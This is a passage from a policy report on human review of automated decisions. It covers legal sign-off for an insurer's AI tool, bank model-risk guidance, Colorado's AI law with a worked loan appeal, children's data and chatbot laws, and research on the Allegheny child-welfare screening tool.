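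These are good reasons to regulate advisers, but they don't justify a complete ban on unlicensed advice. The 28 self-represented people in Charlotin's list had nobody to stop them filing what a chatbot wrote. Licence rules cannot prevent such filings, but they can keep away a trained volunteer who might have noticed the invented case. England already allows more, because legal advice alone is not generally reserved for lawyers there, although some fields such as immigration have their own rules. New York could permit trained volunteers to help with particular forms, require them to pass difficult cases to a lawyer, and set up a complaints process.

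The difference also affects who can do the review that an AI company's contract requires. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review legal advice to an individual, and any document that the individual will sign or file. An experienced debt adviser without a law licence could probably do this review in London, but could not do it in New York unless Upsolve wins its case.

### Legal review of a deployment

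In their other role, lawyers review the insurer's tool before anyone uses it. Counsel must answer six questions.

| Question | What counsel checks for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Which law lets the insurer use patients' records in this way, and whether the contract with the provider covers health data |
| Delegation of power | Which clinicians may deny a request, under what written authority, and who replaces them |
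| Notice | Whether patients learn that AI was involved, and doctors learn who is responsible for a denial |
| Appeal | Whether a patient can reach a new reviewer, and whether the letter explains how |
| Liability | Who pays for a wrongful denial, and whether insurance protects the clinicians |
| Sector licence | Whether the tool or its users need a licence or registration in each state |

In the Australian case Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office then claimed the interest. A majority of the court held that there had been no decision to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. An agency's counsel should therefore ask whether the statute allows software to decide and, if not, which official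 must decide.

Liability is easier to place on the organisation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The insurer should expect the same ruling and negotiate in advance with its provider over who would bear the loss.

In the 2023 text of its directive on automated decisions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to consult their legal services "from the concept stage" to ensure that the system will comply with the law. Lawyers consulted just before launch can often only approve or object. At the concept stage, they can still suggest, for example, that a German public health fund's tool summarise files without recommending an outcome, which might keep it outside the EU's high-risk rules.

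Departments must publish their expert reviews but not this legal advice, so the public cannot see whether the lawyers objected. The directive reserves the government's right to test proprietary software for an audit or court case. The insurer's counsel should negotiate the same right, since a court may order the insurer to explain its denials.

### In-house counsel, outside counsel and the data protection officer

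In-house lawyers know how the claims department works in practice and can join a project early at little extra cost, but they depend on one employer. In Akzo Nobel (2010), the EU's Court of Justice relied on that dependence when it refused to give in-house lawyers' communications the confidentiality that independent lawyers' communications have in EU competition investigations. It reasoned that an in-house lawyer cannot ignore her employer's commercial strategy as easily as an outside lawyer can.

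The insurer could have its own lawyers answer the six questions and could hire an outside firm for the disputed ones, such as whether software may approve requests alone. Law firms, like outside reviewers of the tool, want repeat business, so the insurer should hire both on the same terms.

The German subsidiary will also need its data protection officer, who advises on compliance with the GDPR and monitors it. Under the GDPR, the company may not instruct her on how to do this work or penalise her for it, and her other duties must not create a conflict of interests. In X-FAB Dresden (2023), the Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other role involves deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data. The officer in that case also chaired the works council, which represents employees. Germany's Federal Labour Court later decided that the two posts were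 incompatible.

A general counsel who helps choose which patient records the tool uses should not also be the data protection officer, because she would have to monitor her own decisions. For the same reason, the officer should not approve the launch. She should advise in writing, and somebody else should record why the company did or did not follow her advice.

National law may protect a data protection officer further. In Leistritz (2022), a German company had dismissed its officer, who also headed its legal department, during a restructuring. The Court of Justice allowed Germany to require just cause for such a dismissal, as long as companies can still remove an officer who is unfit or has a conflict of interest.

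### A model sign-off

A manager can't tell the limits of a legal sign-off from the words "approved by Legal." The version below assumes that the insurer's tool runs on Claude and serves only patients whose plans fall under California's SB 1120.

> The General Counsel signed this legal review of the prior-authorisation tool, version 3.2, on 1 December 2026. We reviewed the workflow from request to letter, the provider's contract and usage terms, the register of clinicians with authority to deny, the template letters and the appeals procedure. We did not review, and give no assurance on, the tool's clinical accuracy, its error rates for different groups of patients, its source code, or its use for Medicare Advantage members or patients in other states. We think SB 1120 allows software to approve a request with nobody involved, but the law does not say so expressly and the regulator has not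 confirmed our view. Our sign-off has four conditions: (1) a clinician on the register decides every request that the tool does not fully approve, after reading the patient's file; (2) the system assigns each of these requests to a named clinician as soon as it arrives; (3) out-of-state clinicians sign no denials until the regulator has confirmed that they may; and (4) every letter to a patient discloses the use of AI, and every denial letter to a doctor gives the clinician's name and direct telephone number. This sign-off expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if the provider changes the model, the insurer changes the workflow or the law changes. Once it expires, the tool makes no recommendations until counsel signs again.

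Six months is short, but states keep passing new laws on AI in coverage decisions. Counsel should list what she did not review as carefully as she writes the conditions, so that the executive who approves the launch can see which other reviews are still missing. She should also date the documents she relied on and keep copies, so that she can later show which workflow she approved.

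## Credit, insurance and investment decisions

A lawyer can tell an executive whether she may lawfully launch a tool, but somebody still has to test the model and somebody has to answer for the results. In finance, specialists who did not build the model test it, which the industry calls independent validation, and a named manager answers to the regulator for the business that uses it. Neither the specialists nor the manager reads individual loan applications. An underwriter does that and decides whether to lend, although American federal law generally allows a lender to refuse a consumer loan without involving one.

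### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, two US bank regulators, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on competence, influence and incentives. Suppose a loan model underestimates how often self-employed borrowers default. The model's validator needs the mathematics to find the error and enough standing to stop the lending department using the model for those borrowers. She also needs a reason to look, which is weaker if she belongs to the team that built the model or shares its bonus.

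The 2011 text also explains why a bank cannot leave the challenge to the model's users. Users rarely object to a result that favours them and may conclude that a model is safe because its results are good for business.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. SR 26-2 keeps competence and influence but replaces incentives with "sufficient independence" and drops the remark about pay. It also ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to the bank's organisational structure, which helps a small bank with one statistician. A large bank shouldn't take this as permission to move its validators into the lending department, and it should keep checking how it pays them.

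Under the new guidance, a validator examines the model's design and data, then compares its predictions with actual outcomes. If the model predicted that 4% of 2,000 borrowers would default and 140 did, the real rate was 7% and the model probably needs repair. The bank keeps monitoring the model afterward, because a model built in a boom may fail in a recession. The same principles apply to a model the bank buys, even if the vendor won't show its code.

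A bank finds out when it has lent to someone who cannot repay, but it seldom learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. Validation, which compares predictions with outcomes, is therefore much better at exposing wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals. A lender also needs an appeals process to find the wrongful refusals.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. The agencies accept exceptions, for example for an urgent business need, if the bank gives more attention to the model's limits, tells the relevant people about them and adds controls. A bank might let an unvalidated model score loans under $5,000 while an underwriter decides every case. The guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation, so the bank should set one to keep the exception from becoming permanent.

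The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and, within each bank, to the models that most affect its business.

### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so it can oddly cover only part of a credit decision. If a bank uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements and a conventional scorecard to rate them, the guidance covers only the scorecard, even though a misread salary would make the score wrong. The agencies leave the bank's own governance to determine the controls for the language model. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that bankers must solve the hardest problems themselves.

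In October, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three agencies had started questioning banks about who approves AI agents' actions and whether people remain involved in key decisions (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI under the name "super intelligence". National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists the framework's considerations, which include human approval of consequential decisions, records good enough to reconstruct what an AI system did, and a way to suspend it. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says examiners may look harder at real-time credit decisions. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may pose more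 risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But a bank still has a problem if it cannot answer an examiner's questions about its lending agent, even when the questions don't come from a binding rule.

### Who answers for the model

Britain makes individuals responsible through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018. A regulator must approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can fine a manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in her area, but only if it shows that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

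In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurances that a new computer system was ready. The bank's botched move to that system in 2018 had locked customers out of their accounts. An executive who buys a credit model and relies on the vendor's accuracy figures without checking them runs a similar risk.

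The UK's senior managers regime has no dedicated role for AI, so it can be unclear whether the chief risk officer or the head of lending is responsible for a credit model. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI harms customers. The government has also proposed scaling back the regime, so firms need to check the current rules.

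The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, and it puts its duties on organisations. Before using such a system, a bank or insurer will have to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. A bank can meet the duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules that already apply to banks. European insurers must have an actuarial function that gives an opinion on their underwriting policy, and the actuaries in it are the obvious people to challenge a pricing model.

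National laws under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026, before the AI Act's postponed deadlines. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can obtain human intervention, which includes an explanation, a chance to comment and a review of the decision.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would hold the board and senior management responsible. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and match the controls to the rating. Unlike SR 26-2, the proposal covers generative AI and AI agents. Firms would have 12 months to comply after the final version is issued, so a firm in Singapore may need to check whether that period has begun.

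American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers, have an older system of human review. Their self-regulatory body, FINRA, requires a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed an additional qualifying exam) to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must record who approved it and when.

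Language models could weaken this rule. If a firm sends one newsletter to 4,000 clients, a principal reads it first. If a model writes each client a genuinely different message, each message probably counts as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but usually need not approve in advance. Clients would receive far more AI-written text, and a principal might read less of it. The firm should have a principal approve the model's instructions and sources, and read a sample of the messages before they go out.

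The British manager has more reason to ask awkward questions before a launch because she risks her own money and career. The principal leaves a clearer record because she signs for a specific document. A lender outside both schemes can copy both features by naming one executive for each model and recording the exact version she approved.

### Telling a refused applicant why

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted, and citing internal policy or a low score is not enough. If the age of a car led to the refusal, the letter must say so, even if the applicant cannot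 see why it matters.

Regulation B allows lenders to use complicated models, but they must give accurate reasons for every refusal. A lender that does not know the reasons can only send a vague letter or a false one, and both break the rule. A reviewer who cannot state the reason therefore cannot lawfully approve the refusal, however good the model's record is. Ticking "insufficient income" because it is the closest option on a standard form does not make the refusal lawful.

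In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that the rule it writes has no exemption for complex algorithms. The Bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways for lenders to identify their reasons for denying credit. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants, which can produce different main reasons. The choice hardly matters with four factors, but a machine-learning model may have 200. Software that estimates each factor's contribution gives approximate answers, so the validator should test the explanations as well as the scores.

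If an applicant passes credit scoring but an underwriter refuses her, the refusal letter must give the underwriter's reasons. If the score is inconclusive and the underwriter then refuses her, the letter must give reasons from both the scoring and the underwriter's assessment.

Insurers have a related duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to notify customers when a credit report leads them to refuse cover or charge more. In Safeco v. Burr (2007), the Supreme Court held that even a new customer's first premium can require this notice, but only if it is higher than it would have been without the credit report.

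### Colorado's law

Colorado has added a right to human review. Its 2024 AI act would have required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and a federal lawsuit followed (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*, 2026). A court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

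From 1 January 2027, the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions about lending, employment, housing, insurance and other listed subjects if software materially influences the decision. The organisation making the decision must tell people beforehand that it uses such software. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the software's role and explain how to correct wrong data and ask for a human review. A lender's federal notice can also satisfy the Colorado law if it contains everything that law requires.

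The statute defines the review more carefully than most laws do. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". The definition does not require independence, so the underwriter who refused a loan could apparently review her own refusal. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that draft rules published in August would strengthen the reviewer's independence. The draft would also put an organisation in breach if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome.

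Colorado's review is closer to an appeal than to case review, because the applicant must ask for it after the refusal. The organisation also has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender might use that phrase to deny a review to people it refused a $500 credit card, though a ten-minute check of disputed data would be hard to call commercially unreasonable.

The law exempts many organisations or treats them as compliant. The fictional health insurer's coverage decisions are exempt because federal health-privacy law covers the company, but its hiring decisions are not exempt. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms and unfair discrimination are treated as compliant in their insurance business.

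Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, so patients and borrowers cannot sue under it. Until 2030, he must generally give violators 60 days to fix a violation before he acts, unless it was knowing or repeated. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the exemptions and the lack of private lawsuits. EPIC has reason to worry, because the legislature gave the state's lawyers $46,190 for the first year, assuming they would need 0.4 of an extra post.

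It is still unclear how much influence over a decision brings software within Colorado's AI law. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes one option, under which the state would presume material influence if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the decision matched it. The organisation could rebut this by showing that the decision-maker recorded their own judgement before seeing the output. New York City's hiring law does not require such evidence from employers.

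Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft still went beyond the statute, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the duty to comply. The state had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and he is right that this promise does not bind a later attorney general. The attorney general must adopt the rules by 1 January. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), xAI's lawsuit could still stop the law from taking effect, so a lender should check the status of the rules and the lawsuit before it settles its procedure.

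### One refusal, from score to appeal

Suppose Dana Reyes applies to a Colorado bank for a $14,000 car loan on 11 January 2027. Reyes scores 571 on the bank's scorecard, which approves applicants with at least 600 points and sends everyone else to an underwriter.

| Factor | Average of applicants who just passed | Reyes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 150 | 118 | −32 |
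| Time in current job | 120 | 108 | −12 |
| Missed payments | 180 | 187 | +7 |
| Length of credit history | 154 | 158 | +4 |
| Total | 604 | 571 | −33 |

The underwriter reads the application and the credit report. Reyes earns $4,800 a month and appears to pay $2,060 on existing debts, or 43% of her income. The underwriter agrees that this is too much, particularly for someone who changed jobs five months ago, and refuses the loan on 14 January. The bank has until 10 February to send the federal notice. In its letter, the bank gives both reasons, names the credit bureau, describes the scorecard's role and explains how to ask for a human review.

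On 25 January Reyes writes that in December she paid off another loan, which had cost her $410 a month. The credit report was too old to show the payoff. A senior underwriter who had no part in the refusal checks the lender's closing letter and Reyes's bank statement. Without that loan her payments are $1,650, or 34% of her income. With the corrected data she scores 149 points for debt instead of 118, which raises her total to 602. The senior underwriter approves the loan.

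She finishes within a week. The August draft would allow 45 days, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). In this case that would run to 11 March, and Reyes might have lost the car by then.

| Step | Person and qualification | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before launch | Statistician who did not build the scorecard and can restrict its use | Test results, known limits, approved version |
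| Score | Nobody | Version, data used and their dates, points for each factor |
| Refusal | Underwriter with training in credit policy and written authority for loans up to $25,000 | Documents she read, her own judgement, the principal reasons |
| Notice | Compliance officer who knows the federal and Colorado rules | Copy of the letter and the date sent |
| Appeal | Senior underwriter with authority to override, who did not make the first decision | Reyes's evidence, corrected data, new score, decision and reasons |
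| Accountability | Head of consumer lending, whom the bank has named as responsible for the scorecard | Cause of the error and what the bank changed |

Unlike clinicians who deny medical care, underwriters generally don't need a state licence to decide car loans, so the bank has to use their written authority and training records to show that they are qualified. The first underwriter could have caught the error by asking for a recent bank statement. The head of lending should find out how many other applicants the bank refused on credit reports as old as Reyes's, and have an underwriter reopen those files without waiting for complaints.

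## Decisions about minors

Dana Reyes got her loan because she noticed the mistake and wrote to the bank. A nine-year-old whom software has put in the wrong reading group probably won't notice, and nobody would expect her to write. When a decision concerns a child, the organisation must therefore know both who may review the AI's recommendation and who may act for the child by agreeing to the use of her data, accepting or refusing the reviewer's proposal, and appealing.

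Suppose the fictional insurer's tool recommends denying an operation to a 14-year-old boy who has lived with his grandmother for three years. The insurer finds a competent surgeon to review the file, but the grandmother may have no legal power to appeal for him or to agree to a cheaper treatment. The federal definitions for research with children, reproduced by Middle Tennessee State University, count only biological and adoptive parents as parents, and define a guardian as someone whom state or local law authorises to consent to the child's general medical care. Many states let relatives consent to routine treatment, but an operation may not count as routine. If the boy were in foster care, a county agency or a judge might hold the power to make these decisions, and the foster carer who knows him best might have none.

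When a request arrives, the insurer should record who acts for the child and on what legal basis. If it waits until after a denial, the family loses part of its time to appeal.

### Consent from parents and schools

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects the data of children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 amendments to its COPPA rule took effect on 23 June that year, and operators of websites and apps had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). An operator must post a notice online, send another directly to the parent, and obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects the child's data.

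Consent is verifiable if the method gives reasonable assurance that the person consenting is the child's parent. Operators can use a signed form, a card payment or a call to trained staff. One method in the amended rule uses human review of AI. Software compares the parent's identity document with a new photo of their face, and a trained employee confirms the match. This establishes the adult's identity but not their relationship to the child, so an aunt with a valid passport could pass.

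The amendments also add biometric identifiers to the protected data and require separate parental consent before an operator discloses a child's data, as Alston & Bird's *FTC Publishes Amendments to COPPA Rule* explains. No separate consent is needed if the disclosure is integral to the service, but the FTC does not consider AI training integral. A parent can therefore let a child use a reading app but refuse to let the company share the child's voice recordings with an AI developer.

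A parent's consent to data collection does not determine who may make decisions about the child. A mother who lets an app record her daughter has not agreed to let it move the girl to a remedial class. A teacher with authority over placements still has to review the app's recommendation, and the mother needs a way to object. COPPA, the US children's online privacy law, also does not protect teenagers, because it defines a child as someone under 13.

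Schools often consent to the collection of pupils' data in place of parents. In 2024 the FTC proposed writing this practice into its children's privacy rule. It dropped the proposal because the Department of Education planned to amend its own regulations on pupils' records and the two texts might have conflicted, according to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). The FTC still follows its older guidance, which lets a school consent for parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. A company that also wants to use the data for advertising must ask the parents.

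Accepting a software product's terms on parents' behalf is convenient, since a teacher cannot contact 30 families before every lesson. But a teacher who clicks "accept" may have no authority from the school district to do so, and may not know what the software does with students' answers. Districts should name an official to approve such tools and give that official access to someone who can read the contract and test the product.

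### Companion chatbots

Nobody can review each of a companion chatbot's replies before a minor sees it, so legislators have regulated the chatbot as a system. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to publish and follow a protocol for conversations about suicide that includes referring the user to a crisis service. Operators who know that a user is a minor must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. New York has required a crisis protocol and regular reminders for users of all ages since November 2025. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026.

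Neither California's law nor New York's requires an outside audit or a clinician's approval. An earlier version of the California bill would have required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. From July 2027, operators must instead report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. That count doesn't show how many suicidal users an operator missed, which an auditor could estimate by reading a sample of conversations.

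California's extra duties towards minors also depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never asks about age can avoid some of them. Similarly, employers in New York City can avoid a bias audit by deciding that their software has little influence. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives companies some reason to be careful, but users can sue only after the harm has happened.

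In January 2026 OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure that would have required independent child-safety audits. Operators should check whether California has since adopted that requirement in another form. Even if it has not, an audit would be worth commissioning for a product that encourages teenagers to confide in it.

### What AI companies do when a child is in danger

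Anthropic does not allow people under 18 to use its consumer service. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* describes a change that lets other organisations build its models into products for minors, such as tutoring software, if they add safety features and disclose the use of AI.

For these products, Anthropic recommends measures such as age checks, content filters, a way to monitor and report problems, and guidance for young users. It may also supply child-safety instructions for the model, which it warns are "not infallible". Organisations must comply with child-safety and privacy laws and say publicly that they do. Anthropic audits them periodically and can suspend an account if violations continue. It earns money from the accounts it audits, so it is not an independent auditor. Much of the text is advice that becomes compulsory only after an organisation has a high violation rate.

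The guidelines do not mention parents. Under Anthropic's general policy, a qualified person must review a recommendation to suspend or expel a pupil, and the school must tell the individual concerned that it used AI. A school could follow the wording by telling only the pupil, even if the pupil is nine, but it should tell the parent too.

Anthropic promises to report to the authorities when it detects that a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. Its usage policy contains no similar promise about suicidal teenagers, so developers have to write their own procedure for those cases. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* likewise makes developers responsible for safeguards against child sexual exploitation in their own products.

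OpenAI has said more about what happens when no parent answers. In September 2025 it introduced controls that let parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. If the software detects signs that a teenager may harm himself, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If the team finds acute distress, it alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that month that OpenAI would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. At launch, the company was still working out when it would do so.

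Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot at one in the morning that he has collected enough pills to kill himself. If he never linked his account to a parent's, the reviewer may have nobody to alert. If he did, his mother may be asleep with her phone off. If he says he wants to die because his stepfather beats him, an alert to the household could put him in more danger.

An insurer can often hold a denial until a clinician is free, but a delay would not help this boy. The reviewer needs advance authority to contact a crisis service or the police in an emergency without a parent's agreement, and to bypass the parent when the parent may be the threat. She also needs crisis training, because an unnecessary police visit at night can frighten or injure a child. Privacy law is not a good reason to lack such a procedure, because COPPA lets an operator collect a child's and a parent's names and contact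 details without prior consent to protect the child's safety, if it uses them only for that purpose.

### How research ethics handles a missing authority

Medical researchers have faced both questions of authority for decades. In studies that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports, the plan goes to an institutional review board, a committee that approves research at a university or hospital. Parents or guardians then give permission. Researchers also ask children who are old enough for their own agreement, known as assent. A child's failure to object does not count as assent.

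Guidance that HHS issued in 2005 sets out three kinds of study that a local board may approve:

- A study with no more than minimal risk needs only adequate arrangements for permission and assent.
- A riskier study that may directly benefit the child needs a risk that the benefit justifies, and a balance at least as good as the available alternatives offer.
- A study that cannot benefit the child directly may go only slightly beyond minimal risk. It must be likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition, and the procedures must resemble what such children already experience.

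The board cannot approve any other study, but it can refer one to HHS if the research offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem affecting children. HHS may return the file if it is incomplete or if the board could approve the study itself. Otherwise, HHS chooses experts in fields such as medicine, ethics and law, along with child advocates, and screens them for conflicts of interest. Each expert writes an individual recommendation, and HHS publishes the experts' names and reports for public comment. The Secretary of HHS or a delegate then decides. If the institution refuses to let the public see the study documents, the review stops and the research cannot go ahead.

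HHS had convened only two such panels before 2000, then received more than 20 requests in 2001. HHS and the Food and Drug Administration also drafted joint guidance, *Research Involving Children as Subjects and Not Otherwise Approvable* (2023), so an institution should check for a final version before relying on the 2005 text.

The HHS rules for research with children are a better model for AI decisions than most AI rules, because they tell a reviewer what to do when a case exceeds her authority. She refers it to a named person who can decide, and the child takes no part in the meantime. A public panel can work for a new product, but it is too slow for an emergency such as a boy with pills. The rules also usually don't cover a company that uses its own money to test a chatbot on teenagers. For privately funded studies of this kind, HHS suggests an independent expert panel and a chance for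 the local community to comment. An AI company could use the same procedure before it launches a feature for children that its own reviewers do not feel able to approve.

### An advocate for a child in state care

Children in state care need more protection because the agency that looks after them may also have an interest in the research. eCFR's *§ 46.409 Wards* restricts when a ward may join a study in the third group above, or one that HHS approved after consulting a panel. The study must either concern the child's status as a ward or take place somewhere, such as a school or hospital, where most of the children taking part are not wards.

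The board must then require an advocate for each ward, in addition to the guardian. One advocate may serve several children. Under the text reproduced in LSU (1993), the advocate must have the background and experience to act in the child's best interests throughout the study. The advocate may sit on the board but may have no other connection with the research, the investigators or the guardian organisation. The University of Michigan notes that the Food and Drug Administration has a parallel rule for studies it regulates.

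The rule does not require an advocate for a study that may directly benefit the child, even if the study is risky. People also overlook the rule. Relias Media's *HIV study involving foster children raises questions* quotes Kline, who was amazed that "so few of us were really up to speed" with a requirement that had existed for so long.

The advocate would also be useful outside research. When a county's software recommends moving a foster child to another home, the county may also employ the reviewer and hold legal authority over the child. In that case, nobody involved represents only the child. A county that uses AI for such decisions should appoint an advocate who does not work for the county and can demand that a different official reconsider the move.

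### The Allegheny family-screening tool

When the state suspects a parent of abuse or neglect, it cannot ask that parent to authorise decisions about the child. Since August 2016, child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, so the tool's score matters only for other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use.

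Allegheny County's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains the process. Call screeners gather information from the caller and county records, and the tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Staff see the highest score in the family. The first version predicted both whether a judge would place the child outside the home within two years of an investigation and whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The second version, introduced in late 2018, predicts only placement.

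Supervisors make the final decision on whether to investigate. The first version flagged a placement score of 18 or more as a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could overrule the flag, and the county documented and reviewed each override. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff investigated 61% of the flagged reports and 31% of those with low scores. The second version added a presumption against investigating when the highest score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, and staff must override it to investigate. Investigators and courts did not see the score, so a wrong score could start an investigation but could not influence the investigator's conclusion.

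### When workers rejected wrong scores

A technical fault later let researchers see how staff treat bad advice. Some data reached the model as zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports from the period after launch.

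Staff investigated 66% of all reports that the screen flagged as mandatory. They investigated only 57% of the reports that the fault had wrongly flagged, even though rejecting a flag required a supervisor's approval. Staff were better at noticing risk that the tool had missed. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that deserved a higher score and around 30% of the rest. Among the investigated families, more than half of those whose score was too low then received services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators who opened those cases had not seen the score, so it could not have influenced them.

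Large errors of this kind did not mislead the staff either. When a report should have carried the flag, they were as likely to investigate if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as if the flag was displayed. Most errors were small, so the evidence on large ones comes from fewer reports. Except at the highest scores, staff showed no clear ability to catch scores that were too high, and the families concerned bore the consequences. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the staff could still open the original records and had learned the work before they had the tool. New employees who have always had a score may be worse at questioning it.

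Staff accounts are mixed. In a county survey, 94% of call screeners said they understood what the score predicted, but only half were confident in its ability to assess risk. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites another study in which screeners had received little information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable, and collectively made a game of learning how it behaved. To challenge a high score, a screener needs to know why it is high as well as what it predicts.

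### Race, accuracy and harm to children

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the staff's decisions from 2016 to 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The researchers repeated their earlier analysis after the county sent them corrected data.

| Measure | Tool alone | Staff using the tool |
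|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| White children investigated | 50.0% | 43.1% |
| Gap | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, original data | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Accuracy, corrected data | 48.4% | 50.4% |

The racial gap barely changed when the data changed, so that finding is fairly solid. The accuracy comparison reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either side was more accurate. The tool was never used alone to make decisions, so its results are simulated. They also judged accuracy partly by whether a child later entered care, which an investigation can itself affect.

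A team from Stanford University evaluated the tool twice for the county. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises the second evaluation, which compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. In the later period, staff investigated high-risk children more often and low-risk children less often. The gap between Black and white children in investigations shrank by 32%, but that change was not statistically significant. The gap in cases opened for services shrank by 92%, which was statistically significant. These changes cannot all be attributed to the tool, because the county changed other policies over the same years and the pandemic began in the middle of the second period.

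The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult the score for some reported families but not for others, and they kept full discretion. Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

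The workers did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it drew their attention to information the software lacked, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool outperformed the tool alone, but they had to model that comparison rather than test it, because letting the software decide would have been unlawful and impractical. The trial is also part of a research programme led by the tool's developers.

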